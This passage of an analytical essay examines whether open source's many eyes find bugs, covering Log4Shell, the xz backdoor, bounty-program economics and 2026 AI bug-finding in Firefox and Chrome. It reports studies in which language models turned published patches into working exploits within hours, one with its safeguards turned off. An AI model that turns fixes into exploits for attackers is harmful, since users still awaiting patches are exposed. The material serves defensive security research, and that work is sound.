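Log4Shell is a harder case for the law because the dangerous behavior was a deliberate feature. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events. In 2013 a contributor proposed letting it look up information elsewhere when the recorded text contained a certain kind of instruction. People on the project looked at the feature and accepted it without recognizing it as a flaw. An attacker who got a program to record such text, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. In 2016 two speakers at a major security conference described attacks through the same Java lookup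 mechanism, but nobody reported the danger in Log4j until a researcher at Alibaba did in November 2021.

After Log4Shell became public in December 2021, people found three more vulnerabilities in Log4j within three weeks, one of them in the first fix. Many reviewers found flaws quickly once the publicity around Log4Shell had drawn their attention to the code.

In the third case, the attacker was a trusted maintainer. xz is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years it had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly, and Collin eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on other people's machines through the standard remote login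 program.

Reading the public code would probably not have exposed the xz backdoor. The main part was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository. About five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing a database on a pre-release version of Debian Linux. He noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and published what he had found. The backdoor had reached the test versions of several Linux distributions but few machines in regular use.

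People often cite the xz backdoor both for and against Linus's Law. It counts against the idea that reviewers will catch a bad change, but it fits Raymond's original argument well. Freund was in effect a beta tester who noticed an odd symptom and had the right tools to investigate it. Because he had the source code, he could trace the problem himself, and other people then worked out what the backdoor did. But the discovery depended on luck, since he might not have noticed the backdoor if it had been a little faster.

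A single deep bug refutes the literal claim that all bugs are shallow. But three cases can't show how often openness fails, because they are famous for having gone badly, and few people hear about a flaw that a reviewer caught before release. They also can't show that closed software would have done better. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in Orion, a closed network-management product from SolarWinds, and customers ran it for months before the security firm FireEye discovered it.

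### How many people look

In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured how much code gets reviewed in the 1,000 most downloaded packages from each of the Rust, JavaScript, Python and Ruby collections. For up to ten recent updates of each package, they traced the changed lines to the public repository and checked whether a second person had been involved. Their data go up to the end of 2021.

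| | Share of changes reviewed in the median update | Packages that reviewed every change | Packages that reviewed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 42.9% | 11.9% | 26.1% |
| JavaScript | 5.9% | 0.5% | 42.0% |
| Python | 52.7% | 20.8% | 23.7% |
| Ruby | 31.0% | 3.4% | 24.0% |
| All four | 27.2% | 9.0% | 29.7% |

These figures are probably too high. Imtiaz and Williams counted a change as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged it, even with no sign that anyone had read it. About 40% of the reviewed changes qualified only because a second account had merged or committed them. But the method also misses reviews done outside the tools it checked, and it covers JavaScript packages less completely than the others.

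Small groups of maintainers usually check what outsiders send them but not what they write themselves, so the least reviewed changes come from the people with the most power to do harm. This pattern helps explain the xz backdoor. The packaging problem in that case was also common. One update in five contained at least one file that was not in the public repository, usually for innocent reasons such as automatic code conversion.

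The Linux kernel gets far more attention, but it also needs far more because it changes so quickly. According to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), developers add more than 10,000 patches in each cycle of about two and a half months and discuss them on more than 200 mailing lists. Some patches get in without public discussion. Developers may have a good reason, since discussing a security fix in public would reveal the flaw. But an attacker can search the public record for patches that were never discussed there.

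The best evidence that crowds find vulnerabilities comes from *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021), which identified 2,193 people and organizations that had reported 4,756 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, Mozilla's programs, PHP and the Apache web server. In the kernel, 28% of the reporters accounted for 72% of the reports. But in an average year about half of the reporters to Linux and Mozilla were new, so a small core of experts could not have entirely replaced the crowd.

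These four projects are among the most prominent in open source, yet relatively few people report flaws in them. Linux and Mozilla each gained between 40 and 90 new reporters a year. Only 83 reporters had found flaws in more than one of the four projects, which suggests that experts on one program rarely look at another. Some of the most productive reporters may also have relied more on fuzzers than on reading the code.

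### From finding to fixing

Finding a bug in the Linux kernel may no longer be harder than understanding and fixing it, although Torvalds told Raymond that finding was the bigger challenge. Google fuzzes the kernel continuously with syzbot and publishes the crashes. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tracked 6,946 bugs found this way that developers eventually fixed. The median time from the first crash to a confirmed fix was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. The yearly median has stayed at about three weeks since 2019, although bug-finding tools have improved a great deal.

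On average, half of that time passed before anybody proposed a patch, and another third passed after the fix was in, while syzbot confirmed that the bug was gone. Once somebody understood a bug, the fix was usually small, with the median fix changing five lines in a single file. In that sense Raymond was right that bugs are shallow, but the kernel lacks people with the time to look into each report. Repairs also caused trouble, as they had with Multics, and at least 4% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection.

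Many of these bugs are probably useless to an attacker. A reporter who sends a patch with a private report may also get a faster response. Slow repair occurs in closed software too, and *Increased security through open source* (2008) cites evidence that open projects release patches almost twice as fast as closed ones. Still, syzbot's reports are public, so a slow fix gives attackers time to study the crash.

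### What is left of the claim

The best defense of the claim is that anyone can inspect open code, even if few people do. *Increased security through open source* argues that users of an open program can examine it themselves, hire reviewers of their choice, fix what they find and remove parts they don't need. Users of a closed program have to rely on the vendor for most of this. A Google engineer found Heartbleed by reading OpenSSL's code line by line, and Freund traced the xz backdoor on his own initiative, both without needing anyone's permission. Because so many reporters are new each year, a project can't know in advance who will find its next flaw, so it has good reason to let everyone look.

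Attackers don't need permission either, and Jia Tan exploited open participation as well as open code. This defense of the many-eyes claim therefore shows that openness gives defenders an opportunity, but not that they will use it more than attackers do.

Of the four claims, only the first holds for open-source software in general, and only if the published code is what people actually install. A few famous projects do attract more reviewers, but there is little sign that most widely used packages do. Reviewers with the right experience can find security flaws, but adding reviewers without it seems to achieve little. Whether a flaw then gets fixed depends on a handful of maintainers, and having more people find flaws only gives them more work. A project that wants more than the opportunity for review has to attract skilled reviewers and give its maintainers time for repairs, which usually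 requires funding.

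## What bug bounty programs show about crowds

A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, so it buys the kind of review that most open-source projects can only hope for. It also produces a record of who found which flaw, when, and for how much money, which makes it a good place to watch a crowd search. (AI companies run similar programs for jailbreaks.)

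### From report to reward

A company publishes a table of rewards and the program's scope, the list of products that outsiders may attack. Someone who finds a flaw sends in a report explaining it. The company's engineers then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Google, where most reports contain nothing for a product team to fix. For the rest, reviewers set the reward, paying less if the attack has limitations and more if the report is especially good.

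Bug bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw, so duplicates like those Atefi and colleagues counted earn nothing. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that this makes quick repairs important to researchers too.

Large companies such as Google run their own programs, while many others use a platform such as HackerOne. Public programs accept reports from anyone, and private ones accept them only from invited researchers. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programs attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. So even before language models could write reports, the average participant in a public program submitted about three times as many invalid reports as one in a private program.

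### Thirty-five programs on HackerOne

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tested Raymond's claim on 35 public HackerOne programs, using rewards paid up to February 2016. Discoveries usually surged in the weeks after a program opened and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program gets 16% as many discoveries in its hundredth week as in its first. But programs varied a lot. Twitter's received reports at an almost constant rate, and the one run by VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

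Across programs, the number of bugs found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers h, in proportion to h^1.10. Programs with ten times as many researchers found 12.6 times as many bugs. This looks like strong support for the many-eyes claim, since one would expect a bigger crowd to find the same flaws repeatedly.

But the data consist of rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing. If so, every researcher in the data found at least one bug, and the number of bugs had to rise with the number of researchers. The exponent then shows only that successful researchers found somewhat more bugs each in the larger programs. Those programs may also have had more software to search, which would attract more researchers and contain more bugs.

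Maillart and colleagues also looked at how many bugs each researcher found in a program. The share who found more than x bugs fell as 1/x^1.63. If that curve held from the first bug onward, about one researcher in 400 would find more than 40. The average is finite, so a company can expect only a limited number of bugs from each recruit. They conclude that programs should keep bringing in new people instead of trying to keep the old ones, and they see this as support for the theory of Brady and colleagues. They think each researcher tests a program in a slightly different way and soon runs out of bugs that way can find.

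### A lottery for bug hunters

To explain why researchers move on, Maillart and colleagues modeled a researcher's successive finds in one program. After each find, the researcher has a probability β of finding another. If P_k is the chance of getting as far as the kth further bug, then

P_{k+1} = βP_k.

Rewards rise as the bugs get harder, with each one Λ times the last. The expected reward from the kth further bug is therefore (βΛ)^k times the first reward. If β is 0.5 and rewards rise by 20% each time, the expected reward from each further bug is 60% of the one before, and the expected total from all further bugs is 1.5 times the first reward.

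The model resembles the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin-tossing game. The pot starts at $2 and doubles every time the coin lands heads. The first tail ends the game, and the player takes the pot. Each further toss is half as likely to happen but pays twice as much, so every possible toss adds the same amount to the expected winnings, which are infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. In the model's terms, the game has a β of 1/2 and a Λ of 2. Unlike the gambler, a bug hunter spends time on every round and can quit whenever the next bug no longer seems worth the search.

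In the real data, the total a researcher had earned from one program after k finds grew as k^1.40, while the frequency of kth finds fell as k^−1.85. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the two and got k^−0.45, which falls as k grows. When they counted each person's finds across all programs, the product was k^0.19, which rises slowly. They concluded that researchers do better by spreading their work over many programs.

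That advice may be right, but the calculation doesn't establish it, because it uses the total earned so far, which researchers keep whether they stay or leave. Their decision should depend on the next reward and their chance of getting it. On the fitted curve, only 28% of those who found one bug in a program went on to find a second, but 84% of those who found ten went on to find an eleventh. If β were constant, as the model assumes, these two percentages would be equal. The most likely explanation is that a few researchers are much better or more persistent than the rest. In any case, the figures don't show that individuals run out of things to find.

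### Fewer flaws or fewer searchers

A bounty program's discoveries could fall after launch because the easy flaws have been found or because researchers have left. The K/t law can't explain the early surge on its own. In that law, t is measured from when people first tested the software, which in many cases was probably long before the bounty program opened. If a program opened after five years of testing and effort stayed steady, discoveries would fall by only 17% in its first year. The actual fall is much steeper, so it must have something to do with the crowd. Either people rushed in and soon left, or their first weeks of searching accomplished more than years of earlier testing.

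Maillart and colleagues found some evidence that bug hunters left existing programs for new ones. For each new program that opened in a given month, existing programs received about 1.2 fewer reports on average. Older programs lost fewer reports than newer ones, although the researchers had expected the oldest to lose the most because they should have had the fewest easy flaws left.

Sridhar and Ng disputed this result using HackerOne's own records from 2014 to 2020, which included private programs and more than 50,000 valid reports. They reasonably objected that companies might be more likely to start a program when existing programs are receiving many reports. But that bias would make new programs look less harmful to existing ones than they are, so it can't explain the loss that Maillart and colleagues found. To avoid the bias, Sridhar and Ng used publicized data breaches to predict how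 many companies would start programs, and found that new programs had no significant effect on existing ones. However, their estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a loss of 0.2 reports a month for every new program, and the median program received only four reports a month.

They did find that programs receive fewer reports as they age. A program at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. They attribute the decline to bugs becoming harder to find. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, instead describe a fairly constant rate after the first spike, based on plots of six programs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a rate that falls as 1/t^0.4 drops by only 24% between the end of the first year and the end of the second. On a plot of cumulative reports, this decline would look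 almost like a straight line.

These data sets, like the vulnerability records that Rescorla used, don't show how long people searched. They don't show changes in scope either, and a company that adds products or ships new code also adds flaws. The decline in reports is therefore weak evidence of depletion.

### Who does the work and what it costs

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the programs for the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or $3,000 each. These flaws made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Both programs were cost-effective compared with hiring full-time security researchers.

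Walshe and Simpson reached a similar conclusion about HackerOne in early 2019. The average program paid out about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. Hiring one software engineer in London cost about $65,000 for the first year. But they didn't measure how many flaws such an engineer would find. Sridhar and Ng point out that the study also left out platform fees, management and the cost of sorting through reports.

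Bounties are also cheap because companies pay only for successful searches, whereas employees get a salary even in months when they find nothing. Most people rewarded by either browser program received only one reward, and Finifter and colleagues found that the work rarely paid as well as a full-time job.

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied participation on HackerOne and on Wooyun, a Chinese platform that closed in 2016. Both had large and growing communities, although many companies on HackerOne received fewer reports over time. According to Walshe and Simpson's summary of that study, more than half of the researchers had submitted only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147 each. By early 2019, HackerOne's top 100 researchers had submitted 40,690 of its nearly 72,000 vulnerabilities, and the top five had submitted almost 10%. A company that opens a program to the public gets occasional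 help from many people, but a small group of specialists who work across many programs finds most of the flaws.

Some of the others have little interest in the money. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* describes an earlier study of Wooyun that counted 16,446 vulnerabilities from 3,254 researchers, who then worked mainly for prestige.

### What higher rewards buy

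Economists measure how supply responds to price by elasticity, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. Sridhar and Ng put the elasticity of valid reports at 0.1 to 0.2, so a company that raises its bounties by 10% can expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports. They thought this estimate was probably too low because they couldn't account for the severity of the flaws. Walshe and Simpson likewise found that differences in average bounty explained only about 5% of the variation in reports between programs.

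Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important products stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it:

| Vulnerabilities found | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37 | 50 | 0.21 |
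| With reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 |
| In the most important products | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 |

The overall elasticity is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, but reported flaws in the most important products increased tenfold. Existing participants turned to more valuable targets and were joined by a small group of very productive newcomers, though the total number of newcomers hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to find, whatever the reward, while a minority treat bug hunting as a job and choose targets that pay well.

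The elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.2 to 32, because it is based on about six flaws before the change and 20 after. Reports of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical barely increased, with an elasticity of 0.26. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products in October 2024. Excluding cloud flaws, the total did not rise, but the increases in important products and exceptional reports remained.

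This result also matters for judging whether a product's flaws have been depleted. Before July 2024, someone who saw one report every three months about Google's most important products might have concluded that few flaws were left in them. The higher reward then brought in 20 reports in half a year. Some of the flaws may have been in new code, and Wang and colleagues had no way to know how many flaws existed. But the simplest explanation is that the old reward was too low to justify the effort of finding them. A low number of reports therefore shows only that flaws are scarce at the price the program offers. Attackers may pay more. Brokers who buy flaws, sometimes for people who want to exploit them, tend to offer far higher prices than bounty programs, though only for a few kinds of flaw.

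### When checking became the hard part

Studies of bounty programs mostly count valid reports, but the company has to read the invalid ones too. This used to be easier because, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a well-written report was often a sign of careful work. Now anyone can use a language model to produce a report with the right structure, terminology and error logs, whether or not the flaw exists. The main difficulty is now deciding whether a convincing report describes a real flaw, rather than spotting obviously bad ones.

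On January 31, 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended the bug bounty program they had run with HackerOne since April 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog, describes the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Stenberg had already tried other measures, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped a little.

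Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. His complaint was that his small team didn't have the capacity to pick them out from the rest.

GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, kept its program but split it into a public tier and a permanent invitation-only tier. From July 27, 2026, it cut public rewards by at least half (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). The public reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000 to $30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000. Invited researchers can still earn at least $30,000. GitHub (2026) also set a minimum standard based on a researcher's HackerOne record, though people who don't yet meet it get up to four initial submissions.

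Google went further with the program for its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for those products. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google had complained in March about reports of imaginary or trivial bugs, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). Google still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate program, and has promised an update on the paused one in the first quarter of 2027.

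The paused program had never uncovered many real flaws. In 2023 and 2024, 199 people reported 367 vulnerabilities through it and Google's program for reporting abuse, or about 15 a month for the two combined. A few hundred invalid reports a month would be enough to make the valid ones hard to find.

Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week and receives 20, of which six are valid. Then AI tools bring in another 80 reports, of which four are valid. The team now has ten valid reports instead of six, but if it picks 20 of the 100 at random, it will confirm only two on average. Unlike in Varian's total-effort case, another defender's work can make the system less safe here, because each new report takes up time that the team could have spent on a better one.

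*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, an economic model from November 2026, adds the cost of triage to an earlier model that counted only successful discoveries. This cost depends on how long each report takes to process and how many reports each unit of searching generates. Anti-spam rules reduce the number of people searching, so the vendor saves time on triage but misses some flaws. When the triage cost is low, the missed flaws matter more, and the vendor should let everyone in. Above a certain cost, it does better to keep some people out. The model assumes the triage cost instead of measuring it, so it can't show whether GitHub or Google is above that threshold.

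GitHub's changes fit most of the evidence on rewards. If casual reporters barely respond to price, GitHub can halve their rewards without losing many reports, and if specialists respond strongly, it should pay them well. But specialists who are new to GitHub now start at $10,000 for a critical flaw, and some may go elsewhere. That is a risk because productive newcomers were an important part of Google's gains in 2024.

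Attackers who use AI tools also have to separate real flaws from imaginary ones, but they can stop at the first flaw that works. If one in 20 of a tool's findings is real, an attacker has to check about 20 on average. A vendor with 100 such reports has to check all of them to be sure of finding the five real flaws. A researcher who sends in a working exploit saves the vendor much of that effort.

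## AI bug-finding in deployed software since 2025

A vendor can avoid most of the work that false reports create by running the search itself and requiring the AI to demonstrate each flaw before a person looks at it. In early 2026 Mozilla and Google began doing this on a large scale with Firefox and Chrome, two of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Their results are a real-world test of whether cheap searching can find all of a program's flaws and whether developers can fix flaws as fast as they are found.

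### Mozilla's search of Firefox

Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on risky code, but they raised too many false alarms. In February 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4.6 model scan nearly 6,000 Firefox files and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. Twenty-two of the reports described vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) that Mozilla had to review about five reports for each vulnerability. But Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from that search, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), so most of the other reports described real defects that didn't affect security.

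Mozilla then built its own search system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The system gives the model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers the bug. The model can run its tests, so it can discard its own wrong guesses. Many copies work in parallel, and other software removes duplicates before Firefox's engineers see the results. Using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in place of Opus 4.6, the system found the 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Of these, 180 were high-severity, meaning that normal behavior such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 required unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor.

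The 271 Firefox flaws were not each a way to break into the browser. Mozilla rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and usually doesn't check whether anyone could exploit it. An attacker generally needs at least two flaws, one to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out.

Some of the flaws were very old. Mozilla fixed two that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years, and Google found one in Chrome's sandbox that had survived for more than 13. These ages show that years of fuzzing and bug bounties had failed to remove the flaws. People often also cite them as proof of how capable the models are, but Pesoli and colleagues object that age doesn't indicate how useful a flaw is to an attacker. Nor does age show that a flaw was unknown, because private exploit developers have studied the same code for decades and don't publish what they find.

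### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Mozilla attributes attackers' past advantage to a gap between the flaws machines could find and those people could find. A vendor could run automated tools on all its code but couldn't afford to have experts read all of it. An attacker could pay for months of expert work to find a single flaw the tools had missed. Mozilla says Mythos Preview can find every category of flaw that human experts find, and has found no flaw that an expert couldn't have found. If so, vendors can now search all their code cheaply. Mozilla expects them to find all the defects eventually, because Firefox has a finite number of defects and people designed it in parts they could understand.

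Mozilla adds in a footnote that this may not last. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as the tools improve. Mozilla considers it essential to keep browsers and operating systems comprehensible.

Anderson's million-bug program also had a finite number of flaws, so the argument depends on how soon new discoveries become rare. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces Mozilla's monthly counts through April 2026. The last row of the table is an estimate based on a Mozilla statement that Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. Mozilla said in October that it had released more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025.

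| Period | Firefox security bugs fixed per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 (average) | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| May to October 2026 (estimated average) | About 140 or more |

The number of fixes is far below April's, but some drop was inevitable because April included the first search with a much stronger model. There is little sign that the number is still falling. Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). By then Mozilla was releasing new versions twice as often as in the spring.

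Comparing Firefox releases by their number of CVEs (entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities) would be misleading. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally found bugs under one entry and now gives each its own. In Firefox 150, three entries covered 316 bugs, or about 79 a week over a four-week cycle. Firefox 159 had 167 bugs, or about 84 a week over a two-week cycle. These figures leave out the small updates between versions, but they don't suggest that Firefox was close to running out of flaws.

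Under the K/t law, even this many fixes would have a modest effect. Suppose people had searched Firefox with steady effort for the 21 years since version 1.0 and found 258 flaws in the last year, as Mozilla did in 2025. K would then be about 5,400. The same search would have taken about six more years to find 1,386 flaws, which is seven times the number fixed from February to October 2025. If those flaws were fixed, an attacker would need only 29% longer to find the next one than before the fixes. This is a rough guide, because the real search was not steady and the calculation leaves out new code. But it shows that a vendor can fix well over a thousand flaws and still have many left.

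If Mozilla is right, repeated searches with the same model should find fewer flaws each time. This is hard to check because no published count after April separates the flaws by model. New models keep finding more flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). By then Mozilla had been searching with the strongest available models for nine months.

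New code also adds defects. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that periodic scans of all of Chrome can't keep up with how fast developers change it. Google therefore also has AI tools check each change, and in May alone they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. This is a better reason for optimism than the fact that the number of defects is finite, because a program can become safer as it grows if checks like these catch most new flaws.

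Mozilla also got the strongest models early, which, according to Antipov, it believes let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. A head start helps even if the flaws never run out, because under K/t the outcome depends on how much the defender has searched relative to the attacker. Attackers have begun to catch up. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented the attack.

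### From finding flaws to fixing them

Chrome's figures are larger than Firefox's. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By March 2026, Google had already received more bug reports than in all of 2025. Triaging each report used to take a person five to 30 minutes, sometimes longer. AI tools now filter the reports, reproduce the bugs and send them to the right developer, which Google estimates saves hundreds of hours a month. Other AI tools propose fixes for most vulnerabilities and write tests for them, and developers review the results.

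Mozilla also automated much of the work around its search for bugs, but more than 100 people still contributed code to the effort, which is more than most projects could spare.

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a campaign into stages. Suppose an AI tool produces N reports, of which a fraction π describe real vulnerabilities. The cost of each vulnerability that the maintainers accept and fix is

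(C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (Nπ),

where C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V of checking them, C_R of preparing fixes, and C_T of reviewing and releasing them. Cheaper AI lowers C_G directly, but the other three costs remain unless somebody automates those stages too.

Pesoli and colleagues assume, for illustration, that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour takes between half an hour and two hours to check each of the 112 Firefox reports. Checking them all would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD that produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most about $420 to $830 to generate. Checking a report may therefore already cost as much as producing it, though including a working test with each report would reduce the cost of checking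 considerably.

Some analysts conclude that the main constraint is shifting from finding flaws to fixing them. This describes small open-source projects better than browsers. A volunteer may have to reconstruct unfamiliar code, reproduce the problem, check which versions it affects and coordinate a release, often in the evenings or on weekends. Large numbers of reports, like those that led curl and Google to close bounty programs, take up maintainers' time even when many are correct. Attackers and rich companies can afford the new AI bug-finding tools, but many maintainers can't afford to run them on their own code.

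### From patch to exploit

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. During that time, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. The gap used to be less dangerous because few people could turn a fix into an exploit quickly. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit after disclosure.

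*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., 2026) tested how fast Anthropic's models could turn 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, into working exploits. Mythos Preview produced exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had already released all 18 fixes by the time of the test. But an attacker who had the same model and started when the fix appeared in the public source code could have had the first exploit about 18 days before Mozilla released the fixed version of Firefox. Across the 18 fixes, the median time between a fix appearing in the source code and its release was 19 days. Opus 4.8, which was already publicly available, produced two exploits with its safeguards turned off.

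They also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview again produced eight exploits, for about $2,000 each, and every one gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model could therefore learn from a patch without the source code, though this took more tools and preparation. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14 and turned at least one into a full exploit, so companies that postpone patches with low ratings may be taking a larger risk than they think.

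The Firefox test covered only the JavaScript engine, without the sandbox around it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, tested GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, on the complete browser. Using only the information available when each version came out, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a web page, and cost about $1,000 in computing.

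| Test or attack | Target | Time to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Just under an hour for the first, about 12 hours for all eight |
| GLM-5.3 | Six versions of the full Firefox browser | 12 to 48 hours |
| Real attackers | Marimo, a programming tool | 9 hours 41 minutes after disclosure |
| Real attackers | Langflow, a tool for building AI agents | 20 hours after disclosure |

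The times to the first known attack on Marimo and Langflow come from Digital Today, a Korean news site, and reporters are more likely to write about fast attacks than slow ones. The two laboratory studies leave out some of an attacker's work, such as finding victims and avoiding detection. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preparation, so $1,000 is the cost of repeating an attack after that preparation is done. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about the same total spending, although Ament and colleagues warn that they might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model.

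The published fix was not enough to attack the most recent Firefox versions, because the attack also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 after Epoch AI reported it. Months of searching with stronger models had evidently left at least one flaw in Firefox that a cheaper model could use.

Pesoli and colleagues cite figures from the security company VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities cataloged that year. But of the 884 vulnerabilities for which it first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025, attackers had exploited 29% on or before the day of publication. Faster patching cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch, but defenders could prevent them by finding the flaws first.

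Finding more flaws also means publishing more fixes. The average number of flaws whose fixes are public but not yet shipped equals the rate of fixes multiplied by the average delay, as in a queue. With 21.5 fixes a month and a 19-day delay, about 13 flaws would be open to study at any time. If Mozilla publishes seven times as many fixes, it has to cut the delay to less than three days to keep the number at 13. It now ships updates every week, so the average wait is about three and a half days if every fix makes the next update, which is much shorter than 19 days but still longer than GLM-5.3 needed.

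Antipov describes two further measures. Mozilla has gone back to keeping the tests that accompany its fixes secret until the update is out, because a test can reveal how a flaw works. It also plans to publish fixes for different layers of Firefox at different times, so that attackers never have a published flaw in the rendering code and one in the sandbox at once. This should make attacks harder, since attackers have to find the second flaw on their own, although the Epoch AI attacks show that they sometimes can.

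### When a rumor is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that an attacker may not need the patch to work out the exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his account of using his own AI agents to find an unpublished exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", which he could have used well before the public patch was available.

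This makes sense if attackers search at random. An attacker normally gains nothing by concentrating on a hundredth of a program, because that part contains only a hundredth of the flaws. But if he learns from a rumor that the part does contain a flaw, and the flaw is otherwise as hard to find as any other, he can find it in a hundredth of the time that searching the whole program would take.

Open-source projects often depend on embargoes, in which a few trusted people prepare patches for a flaw before anyone else learns of it. Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, concludes that such speed calls for new processes. An embargo seems much riskier if one vague remark can reveal the flaw. But the evidence is one expert's experience with software he knows well, and nobody has measured how often a rumor leads an agent to the right flaw. Preparing fixes in complete secrecy would also exclude some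 people who could help test them and leave distributors as unprepared as they were for Copy Fail.

### Who can patch in time

Schneier (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that AI bug-finding favors defenders if they can make patches and get them to users quickly. Much of the disagreement about who benefits arises because some products nearly meet this condition and others can't.

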